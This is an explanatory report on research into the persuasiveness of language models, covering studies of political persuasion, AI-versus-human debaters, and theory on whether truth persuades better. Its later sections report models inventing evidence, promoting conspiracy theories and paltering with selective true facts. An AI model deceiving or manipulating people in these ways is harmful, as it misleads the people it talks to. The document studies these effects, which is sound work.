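In the 2025 experiments, as in the 2026 study, an AI system used web search to check the claims. It rated 466,769 of them, and a claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores matched the automated ones fairly well (a correlation of 0.84). All 198 came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the automated scores were reliable for other models.

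Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but accuracy was lower where persuasion was strongest. This table shows the share of accurate claims for the two most persuasive models.

| Model | With the information prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Given the information prompt, an instruction to use high-quality facts, the models produced more facts, but of lower quality. GPT-4.5's scores differ by 12 to 16 points between two experiments that used issues from the same list, so a small gap between two models in one experiment may mean little.

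Newer models weren't reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model. GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older than GPT-4.5, did about 13 points better. The post-training that made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more persuasive than its predecessor also made it 12.5 points less accurate.

In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations, the models made 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average for all conversations was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. The 500 conversations therefore contained an average of about seven inaccurate claims and sixteen accurate ones, compared with about one inaccurate and five accurate across all conversations.

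David Rand, a senior author of the 2025 paper, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model that has to keep producing claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly, and greater accuracy didn't always make models less persuasive. Models that imitated successful conversations became 4.9 points more accurate and were no less persuasive. The reward model, which did raise persuasion, lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points. An operator who wanted a truthful model might therefore be able to improve its accuracy, at least up to a point, with little or no loss of persuasiveness.

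### Whether the false claims did the persuading

The 2025 experiments give some evidence that false claims don't make models more persuasive, even if the more persuasive models make more of them. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate, and it was 0.73 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, after the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were not reliably more persuasive. Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth.

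However, the fabrication test was weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The two versions of the model therefore made much the same claims. A propagandist who supplied a few well-chosen lies might do better than a model that made up statistics on request. The safest reading is that false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and that there were more of them because there were more claims overall. A later section covers experiments that test this more directly.

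Listeners also seemed unable to tell true claims from false ones. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to people's sense of having learned a lot. These results give little reason to expect an audience to reward accuracy within a single conversation.

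### Voters in three elections

Opinions about policy may be easier to move than loyalty to a candidate. In three national elections, Lin and colleagues tested models that argued for one candidate or the other. Waldron (2026) reports the results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 US election. When the model argued from policy, the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of television-style advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

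In studies of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, language models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Opinions may have moved more there than on Donald Trump largely because most Americans had firm views on Trump by 2024, while probably few people had firm views on psychedelics law. People who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American.

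*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that participants in the US exchanged only three rounds of messages with a model instructed to be respectful and factual. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about a candidate's personality. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding the model's purpose.

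Most of the models' claims were accurate, but in all three countries, models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models that argued for left-leaning ones. The gap was widest for the pro-Trump model. Lin and colleagues checked the claims with an AI fact-checker, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people reached the same verdict. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, compares this to the frequent finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the cause is uneven knowledge in the models.

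In the US, the more accurate model was also more persuasive. That can't count as evidence that truth persuades better, because the two models promoted different candidates to different voters. It does show that models told to be factual may not be equally accurate on both sides of a dispute. The same could happen in a war if a model's training text covers one side's case better than the other's.

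### Canvassers and champion debaters

None of these results shows whether a skilled human would have done better. To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four further experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. Human persuaders and AI models argued by text for the same ten British policy positions, and the people they were trying to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a human or a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all given the information prompt from the earlier work.

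The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect against the control group.

| Persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
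| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

No individual human was clearly better than the AI average. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They made more claims afterwards, but their improvement of about one point could be due to chance.

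Speed seems to explain much of the AI's advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the models write short messages at a human pace, their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with a range from −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. People also rated the slowed models' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell only about half as much.

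Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the number of claims explains much of the AI's lead. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, it predicted almost 90% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of *accurate* claims predicted 75%. But the number of claims can't explain everything. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their claims more carefully or fitted them better to what the other person had just said.

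The comparison favours the AI in some respects. Canvassers usually speak to people, but here they had to type. Nobody could paste in prepared text or start writing before the other person had finished, although a real campaigner could do both. The persuaders were also all strangers to the people they talked to, so the result may not hold against a friend or a trusted local figure.

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI persuasion can change what people do as well as what they report, though giving up part of an unexpected pound is a very small sacrifice.

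### How long the shift lasts

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the change in participants' opinions remained a month after they talked to GPT-4o. In the US voter experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

In the longest follow-up, from the 2026 study, 2,782 people rated the same issues again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The charity appeals had no measurable effect after four and a half months, whether they came from the AI or the canvassers.

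A lasting change of two points from a single chat is still notable, and its persistence makes it less likely that people simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. Timing would matter a lot to a propagandist, though, because a conversation the day before a vote or an evacuation could have most of its effect, while one held the previous winter would have little. Regular conversations might sustain or even increase the effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

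### Why an earlier review found no gap between AI and humans

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. They estimated an average difference of 0.02, with a range from −0.05 to 0.09. These figures are in Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

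This seems to contradict the 2026 study because the two measured different things. The seven studies provided twelve comparisons between AI and humans. In seven of those, people read a single fixed message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The GPT-3 propaganda experiment is one of them. Someone writing a fixed message can take as long as necessary, and the reader gets about the same amount of text from either source, so a model's ability to produce a lot of relevant material in seconds gives it no advantage. The slowed-down models in the 2026 study were similarly limited, and they too only matched the humans.

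The other five comparisons did involve conversation, but with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 or Claude 3.7. Hölbling and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2025, before most of the models in the 2026 study existed. The 2026 study also gave those newer models the prompt that earlier work had found most effective.

The twelve results behind the average of 0.02 also differ a good deal. About three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so AI probably did better in some settings and humans in others. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, topic and format together, conversation did much better than fixed messages, but they warn against relying on this because they had only twelve results. The same analysis implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

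The wartime operations that companies have documented mostly used models to write posts and articles, so the meta-analysis is the better guide to how persuasive that material is likely to be. A model saves the propagandist labour and can match a human writer, but there is little reason to expect its articles to be more convincing than a person's. The larger effects apply when an operator can keep people in a conversation for about ten minutes.

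## Why might truth persuade better than falsehood?

In theory, truth has an advantage when listeners can check what they hear or know which speakers are reliable. When they can do neither, a liar can do at least as well as an honest speaker. That would fit the experiments on AI persuasion, in which true and false claims seemed to work about equally well on people who couldn't tell them apart.

### The old case for truth

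Aristotle held in *Rhetoric* that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites. He thought people have enough of an instinct for the truth to find it most of the time, and that true claims are practically always easier to prove and believe. He therefore blamed wrong court decisions on the speakers who had argued the better case badly.

He also described audiences with whom this fails. Some people can't follow an argument that requires instruction, so a speaker has to start from what everybody already accepts. Judges in a lawsuit decide other people's affairs and tend to give in to whichever side pleases them. Citizens in a political assembly judge better because their own vital interests are at stake. By that reasoning, a family deciding whether to leave a city under attack should weigh a warning more carefully than a voter in a neutral country weighs a video of the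 same attack. But the family may have only an hour to decide and no internet connection.

Aristotle added that people rely heavily on the speaker's character where certainty is impossible, and that a good speech makes the speaker seem credible. A language model can seem credible by writing as a worried neighbour.

The best-known statement of the case is in Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), which attacked the English Parliament's rule that books needed a licence before printing. Milton wanted Parliament to let truth and falsehood compete, asking "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?"

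Milton did not open the encounter between truth and falsehood to everyone. He refused to tolerate Catholicism, and he recommended "the fire and the executioner" for harmful books published without a registered printer. In modern terms, he wanted to keep out harmful propaganda that hid its source. He also conceded that a new truth can at first look less plausible than many errors because of prejudice and custom.

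### Why a true claim may be easier to defend

Neither writer explains in much detail why truth should persuade better. One reason is that a real event leaves evidence that nobody has to invent. The strike on the school in Minab left graves, footage and a damaged building, and anyone who denied the strike had to explain away all of them.

Each detail a liar invents also adds to the risk of being caught. Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of catching each invented detail, independently of the others. With ten details, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 25, roughly the number of claims that the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made in a conversation, it is 93%. Real checks aren't independent, since someone who can check one detail can probably check several. And if nobody checks, inventing more details adds no risk.

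Language models make it easier to invent details that fit together, while true accounts often conflict. Witnesses to a real explosion may disagree about the time and the number of dead, and a propagandist can present these disagreements as proof that the witnesses invented the explosion.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are harder to fool than most of us assume. On his account, they compare a new claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons given for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. These checks would make people hard to persuade, but they favour the truth only if people's existing beliefs are roughly right. Otherwise they lead people to reject true claims, as when some Iranians in June 2025 assumed that their government was inventing deaths from air strikes.

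In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, published on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes asymmetric weapons, which are methods of persuasion that favour whoever is right, from symmetric weapons, which work for anyone. Violence, stirring speeches and documentaries are symmetric. For example, the side with the better film-makers will make the better documentary whatever the facts are. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least in ideal conditions, because the side that is right can produce stronger evidence.

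Alexander's conditions are demanding. Both people must choose to take part, respect each other, keep to an agreed question and be willing to change their minds, with no audience cheering them on. Even then, he expects any one conversation to change their views only a little.

A private chat with a language model meets some of these conditions, but the operator has already set the model's conclusion, so only the human can change their mind. The method also stops being asymmetric if the human can't tell true claims from false ones, as seemed to be the case in the 2026 study of debaters and AI. By Alexander's test, a fact-filled conversation with an AI is then closer to a documentary than to a debate.

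An asymmetric method also favours whoever is right about a particular claim, even if they are on the worse side of the war. For example, a country defending itself against an invasion may have bombed a hospital, and its enemy would then have the advantage in a fair debate about the bombing.

### Persecution and appealing lies

John Stuart Mill supported free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859), but he thought Milton's kind of optimism went too far. He called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplace. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought Christianity survived in the Roman empire because the persecutions were short and far apart. He argued that people are often as zealous for error as for truth, so enough punishment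 will generally stop either from spreading.

Mill argued that the real advantage of a true opinion is that later generations can rediscover it until it appears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it. This works much better for general truths than for facts about a single event. A later scientist can rediscover a law of nature, but no one can work out who died in a bombed building once the witnesses are dead and the records have burned. Mill was also thinking of centuries, whereas Iran's government could keep foreign reports from many people for weeks during the 2026 internet blackout without having to refute any of them.

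Censorship may also weaken the beliefs it protects. Mill warned that people who don't know the grounds for a true belief may give it up at "the slightest semblance of an argument". A government that blocks all enemy propaganda may leave its citizens with no practice in answering it.

Lies can also win by being more appealing. Alexander quotes the journalist Tim Harford, who observes that important truths are often stale and dull, while new and more engaging claims are easy to manufacture. For example, an honest supporter of Iran could not show an American aircraft carrier in flames until one had been set on fire, but anyone with a video generator could show it immediately.

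Novelty and flattery help a lie in different ways. A surprising claim attracts attention but, if Mercier is right, is also harder to believe. The most useful lie probably adds new details to a message people already accept, such as a report of a victory for people who already expect to win. Novelty should matter more in a feed, where posts compete for attention, than in a conversation, where the model already has the listener's attention.

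Harford also relied on research into a "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief makes people hold it more firmly. As Alexander recounts, another team tried to replicate that work and found the opposite. The two teams then ran a larger study together and found that fact-checking generally doesn't backfire. Corrections that arrive late, or reach fewer people than the lie did, may therefore be a bigger problem than corrections that fail to persuade.

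### What a liar can say that an honest speaker can't

A simpler argument against truth having an advantage requires no psychology. A liar can say everything an honest speaker can, as well as falsehoods. If listeners trust both equally, the liar's best message must be at least as persuasive as the honest speaker's.

Let *v(m)* be how far a message *m* moves the listener, *T* the set of true messages, and *M* the set of all messages. Because *M* includes *T*, the highest value of *v* in *M* is at least as high as the highest value in *T*. The two are equal if the most persuasive message is true.

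Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose among draft replies. Suppose three of twelve drafts contain false claims and a truth-constrained operator deletes them. The best of the remaining nine can't have a higher predicted score than the best of the twelve. But if the reward model overrates invented statistics, deleting the drafts that contain them can make the chosen reply more persuasive. A ban on lying can therefore help a persuader who misjudges which lies will work.

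A more important limit is that trust can change. *Markets for Rhetorical Services* recounts how American pamphlets for Dr. Shoop's tonics contained outright lies and at first increased demand. Customers then learned that any firm could make fantastic claims, whatever the quality of its products, and became so sceptical that the American advertising market essentially collapsed. Honest sellers presumably lost their audience too. Demand for advertising agencies recovered after the First World War, in which successful propaganda had shown how effective such methods could be.

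Customers had time to learn from those pamphlets. But if a lie only has to work once, for example by sending people down the wrong road during an evacuation, their later distrust may not matter to the liar.

### How much a reliable speaker's word is worth

A rational listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much weight to give a speaker's record. The listener starts with some odds that a claim is true. When the speaker asserts it, the listener multiplies those odds by the chance that the speaker would assert it if it were true, divided by the chance that the speaker would assert it if it were false.

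Imagine 100 air strikes, of which 30 hit a military target and 70 hit a civilian site. Someone who knows only these proportions will think that any one strike had a 30% chance of hitting a military target, or odds of 30 to 70. Suppose also that people approve of a strike if they think the target was at least 50% likely to be military.

A careful spokesperson announces a military target after 90% of the strikes that hit one and, by mistake, after 10% of the others. Each announcement multiplies the odds that the strike hit a military target by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which raises them from 30:70 to 270:70, a probability of 79%. Out of 100 strikes, the spokesperson makes 27 correct announcements and 7 wrong ones, so 79% of the announcements are correct, and the public approves of all 34 announced strikes.

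A careless spokesperson says the target was military after 90% of all strikes, whatever they hit. The claim multiplies the odds that the target was military by 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1. Listeners who know the spokesperson does this still put the chance at 30% and approve of none of the strikes, although 27 of the 90 claims are true.

Now suppose both spokespeople comment on all 100 strikes from anonymous accounts, and listeners can't tell them apart. The listeners see 124 announcements, of which 54 are true, so they give each a 44% chance of being right. The multiplier is now only 1.8. The careless spokesperson gains credibility, the careful one loses it, and neither wins approval for any of the strikes.

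The careless spokesperson does best if listeners mistake him for the careful one. They then give each announcement a 79% chance of being true and approve of 90 strikes, compared with the 34 that the careful spokesperson could get them to approve. Like the liar, he has a wider choice of what to say, and the listeners' mistake gives him the trust he needs to use it.

The credibility argument applies only to speakers whom listeners can identify and whose record they know. An operator who runs a truth-constrained model behind a fake account gets no credit for the constraint, because readers don't know about it. A label such as "truthful AI" won't help much, since a liar can use the same label. Listeners need to be able to compare the model's past claims with what happened.

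### When silence counts as bad news

A speaker who never lies can still keep quiet about unfavourable facts, but in some conditions listeners can infer from the silence that the speaker is hiding something. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained this using the example of a box of apples.

The buyer can see that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and knows the seller has counted them. The seller isn't allowed to lie but doesn't have to give the number. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Sellers gain nothing from vagueness, so they give the true number.

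The same reasoning applies to an army that says "no more than twenty" civilians died in a strike. If it could have proved that only nineteen died, it would have. A careful listener therefore assumes that twenty died, and would assume a higher number if the army said nothing. Grossman assumed that the buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, so this pressure towards honesty doesn't depend on reputation.

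In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding data, the buyer assumes that the withheld data are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

The conditions are strict, and war breaks most of them:

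- **The claim has to be cheap to verify.** Grossman's buyer can count apples, but can't verify that a product will "make the buyer happy". It is easier for an army to prove where a missile landed than what its commanders believed about the building.
- **Listeners have to know that the speaker has the information.** *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines what happens when they don't, and finds that the pressure to disclose breaks down. In the days after a strike, a government can say that it is still assessing what happened, and this may even be true. Someone who knew of the unreleased Pentagon review of the Minab strike, but not its contents, would have had better reason to suspect bad news.
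- **Listeners have to be suspicious enough.** Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't heard unless they got repeated feedback. Audiences in a war rarely get such feedback, because they may never learn what a government held back.

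Listeners also have limited time. Milgrom considered a salesman with more than *k* facts to report and a buyer who can take in only *k*. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable facts. The buyer isn't fooled, and assumes the omitted facts are no better than the worst one reported.

This matters for a language model because it can draw on so much material. Five favourable facts are strong evidence if there were only six to choose from, but they are little evidence if a model picked them from six thousand, since it could probably have found five for the other side as well. A rational listener would discount them, but only after realising how many facts the model had to choose from.

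### A slanted inquiry that never lies

A government can persuade more effectively by controlling which questions its investigators ask than by simply telling the truth or lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run, and must then report the full outcome. The judge reasons perfectly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, but still convicts 60% of all defendants when only 30% are guilty.

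The same numbers apply to the 100 strikes. If the government says nothing, people put the chance that each strike hit a military target at 30% and approve of none. If it publishes an inquiry that always finds the truth, they approve of the 30 strikes that hit a military target.

Suppose instead that the investigators are asked only whether there was any military equipment within 200 metres. The answer is yes for all 30 real military targets and, if the distance is well chosen, for 30 of the 70 civilian sites. The government reports every answer accurately.

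People hear "yes" after 60 strikes. Half of those hit a military target, so the probability that the target was military is 30 ÷ 60, exactly the 50% they require, and they approve. They hear "no" after the other 40 strikes, conclude that the target was certainly civilian, and disapprove. The government wins approval for 60% of its strikes without making a false statement.

The government can't win these people's approval for more than 60% of strikes. A rational listener's beliefs, averaged over everything the inquiry might report, must equal the 30% that the listener started with. Approval requires a belief of at least 50%. If the share of strikes that win approval is *x*, then 0.5 × *x* can't be more than 0.3, and *x* can't be more than 0.6. The government reaches this limit if the inquiry's reports leave listeners with a belief of exactly 50% when they approve and 0% when they disapprove.

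More generally, the limit is the starting belief divided by the belief required for approval. If people required 90% certainty, the slanted inquiry would win approval for only 33% of strikes, hardly more than the honest inquiry would. The government therefore gains little by slanting an inquiry when its audience has high standards of proof.

The table shows how the government fares under each approach.

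| What the government does | Belief after a report of a military target or nearby equipment | Strikes approved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | No report | 0 |
| Publishes a fully accurate inquiry | 100% | 30 |
| Uses a spokesperson known to be careful | 79% | 34 |
| Uses a spokesperson known to be careless | 30% | 0 |
| Publishes the slanted inquiry | 50% | 60 |
| Uses a careless spokesperson whom people mistake for a careful one | 79% | 90 |

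Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that a speaker gains at least as much from designing the inquiry as from any other form of communication with the same rational audience, including forms that allow lying. A liar can exceed 60 only if the audience mistakes them for someone more reliable, as in the last row. If the audience understands the speaker's methods, the speaker does best by telling the truth selectively.

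The result depends on people trusting the government to publish whatever the investigators find. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers an official body whose report is sometimes replaced by whatever message the leader wants, without the audience being able to tell. Suppose people know that the government replaces one report in ten with a "yes". They would then hear "yes" after 64 strikes on average, of which 30 hit a military target. That is 47%, just under the required 50%, so approval drops from 60 strikes to none.

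The government could win it back by slanting the inquiry less, so that "yes" reports would stay credible even with some false ones among them. But if it rewrote half of all reports as "yes", even a perfectly accurate inquiry wouldn't be enough, because only 30 of every 65 "yes" reports would be correct. A government that wants to use slanted truth therefore needs a reputation for not altering findings.

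The approvals are also fragile. People who approve at exactly 50% will change their minds if they see any credible evidence against the government, such as a photograph of a classroom. The calculation assumes that nobody else supplies evidence, which is rarely true when the other side is also publishing.

Real audiences don't know the exact design of an inquiry, either. In *Bayesian persuasion*, Karthik Tadepalli, an economist who relates the model to persuasive AI, expects that in most cases nobody could define the full set of possible states of the world. People who don't realise that the 200-metre question is slanted might mistake "yes" for proof. The government could then widen the distance and win approval for more than 60 strikes without saying anything false.

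### When each argument predicts an advantage

True claims should persuade better than false ones when listeners can check the details before they act and can hear from both sides. Milton and Alexander had this situation in mind. Mercier's checks also help, as long as people's existing beliefs are fairly accurate. None of this requires listeners to know who is speaking.

Under the credibility argument, a truthful speaker gains only when people can connect a message with the speaker's earlier ones, so an anonymous account among many gains nothing. Disclosure theory predicts full honesty only from speakers who are known to have the facts and can prove them easily, and only if the audience treats silence as suspicious.

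Liars have the advantage when people trust every speaker equally, can't check the claim in time, and won't meet the speaker again. New or flattering lies do best where posts compete for attention. Persecution helps whichever side controls the prisons and internet access, whether or not it is telling the truth. True but slanted reporting does best when people trust the reported facts but have no say in which facts are investigated.

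A single war can contain all of these situations. An anonymous account is in a good position to lie about a distant strike in the first hour after it happens. A government would struggle to use a labelled chatbot to deceive residents about which bridges are open, because they would find out when they tried to cross that day.

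## Do language models persuade better when the claim is true?

When listeners are unsure, language models argue for a false claim about as successfully as for a true one. True claims persuade better mainly when listeners are already confident of the right answer, or when the model won't lie. In the studies of political persuasion, researchers could only count true and false claims after each conversation. Three other sets of experiments give a cleaner test, because the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the true side or the false one.

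### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

Some of this research grew out of attempts to correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and give each of them evidence tailored to their beliefs. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. But the model only argued against the theories, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have been as good at promoting them.

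Researchers ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A language model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The experiments had no control group, so the effects are changes from participants' own earlier ratings.

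One experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to refuse as little as possible, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by about 14 points when the model promoted a theory and fell by about 12 when it argued against it, but the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Standard GPT-4o, with its usual safeguards and the same permission to invent evidence, gave similar results, so the safeguards evidently did little to stop it from promoting the theory.

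The last of the four experiments tested newer models. The table shows how far three of them moved beliefs in the direction the researchers assigned.

| Model | Rise in belief when promoting the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when promoting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

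Averaged across the three models, the effect is about 20 points in each direction. Claude made up far less than the other two and promoted the theories at least as well. A persuader may therefore gain little from extra lies, but three models are too few to establish that.

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against it instead. As a result, belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people whom the researchers had assigned to hear the case for it. Fewer than 4% of the model's claims in those conversations were false.

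The truth had one advantage that doesn't show up in the averages. Very large changes of mind, such as shifts of 40 points or more, were more common when the model argued against a theory than when it argued for one. A few people seem to have found a piece of evidence decisive, and this happened more often with true evidence than with invented evidence.

People were also more careful about what they would repeat than about what they believed. Before and after the conversation, participants who talked to the newer models wrote a mock social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to publish it, though nobody actually posted anything. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would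 publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people are wary of damaging their reputation by sharing something false. If so, a propagandist who relies on converts to spread the message would get less from a successful lie than the change in private belief suggests.

The results are less clear on what participants thought of the model that had misled them. The researchers write in their summary that people rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the model that argued against the theories, and trusted AI more afterward. But an analysis in the same paper that pools all four experiments gives the opposite result, by 0.23 standard deviations. If misleading people did lower their opinion of the model, the effect was small.

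A correction reversed the damage, at least immediately afterward. Participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have given them false information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. On average, they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Few victims of wartime propaganda would get a correction like this. Nobody else normally has the transcript of a private chat, and the researchers themselves had just warned these participants about false information from the AI.

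### A model told to use only true statements

The researchers also gave the standard GPT-4o the same task, but replaced the permission to invent evidence with an instruction that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". The model was as effective as before when it argued against the theories, moving belief by 11.0 points, but it moved belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them.

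Part of that drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. In a sample of these, the model often began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in such cases.

The rest of the drop came from weaker arguments. If the overall rise was 4.6 points and belief fell by 14.4 points in about one conversation in seven, it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the others. The researchers put that rise at 64% of the standard model's effect without the instruction, which implies an original effect of about 12 points. By this rough arithmetic, weaker arguments explain about 4.4 points of the drop, and the model's failure to argue as instructed explains about 3.3. The researchers emphasize the failures more.

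Even when the model did argue for a theory, it was about 3 points less persuasive than when it argued against one. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that arguments for the true side are more persuasive in themselves, but the uncertainty range runs from 0.06 to 6.1 points, so the real difference may be tiny.

The comparison with the earlier experiments is also imperfect. The truth-constrained experiment took place separately, with participants 11 years younger on average, and the researchers did not preregister its analysis. No repeat of it on a model newer than GPT-4o has appeared. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without being told to, but Claude, Gemini and Grok did not.

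The 11.0 points may be the more useful result for an operator deciding whether to constrain a model. Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful did not make it less persuasive when the claim was true, so an operator arguing for a true claim would have had little reason to let it lie.

### How true statements mislead

The truth-constrained model still made people more likely to believe theories that were nearly all false. It did so largely by paltering, which involved picking out suggestive facts, leaving out the context, and placing facts side by side to imply something untrue.

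Suppose an army shells a bread queue. When someone asks about the attack, the army's chatbot replies that the first photographs appeared online within four minutes, that the enemy staged a video of an attack last year, and that no independent investigator has visited the site. All of this may be true. A reader who doesn't know that the army has kept investigators out could easily conclude that the enemy staged this attack too.

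The researchers distinguish whether each statement is true (local truth) from whether the conclusion it supports is true (global truth), and find that the two can be only weakly related. Even when GPT-4o was free to lie, it mostly used accurate material. When the retrained GPT-4o promoted a theory, about 27% of its supporting claims were false, compared with 12% when it argued against one. In the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims, it still raised belief by 10.7 points, compared with 5.1 points for the truth-constrained model in its own most accurate quarter. Checking claims one by one would therefore miss much of what made these conversations misleading.

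Persuaders who are free to lie have little need to rely only on paltering, which is misleading people with technically true statements. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, looked for paltering in 3,563 conversations about questions with known answers. It was common, but only 51 conversations (1.4%) contained it without any outright falsehoods. Paltering and flattery were both associated with greater success in changing people's answers, while outright false statements were not. The result should be treated with caution because the human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading, which also suggests that paltering would be hard to police.

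### What the listener already knows

One experiment appears at first to show that true claims persuade far better than false ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Most quiz takers chatted with a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers told the partners to argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, and human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

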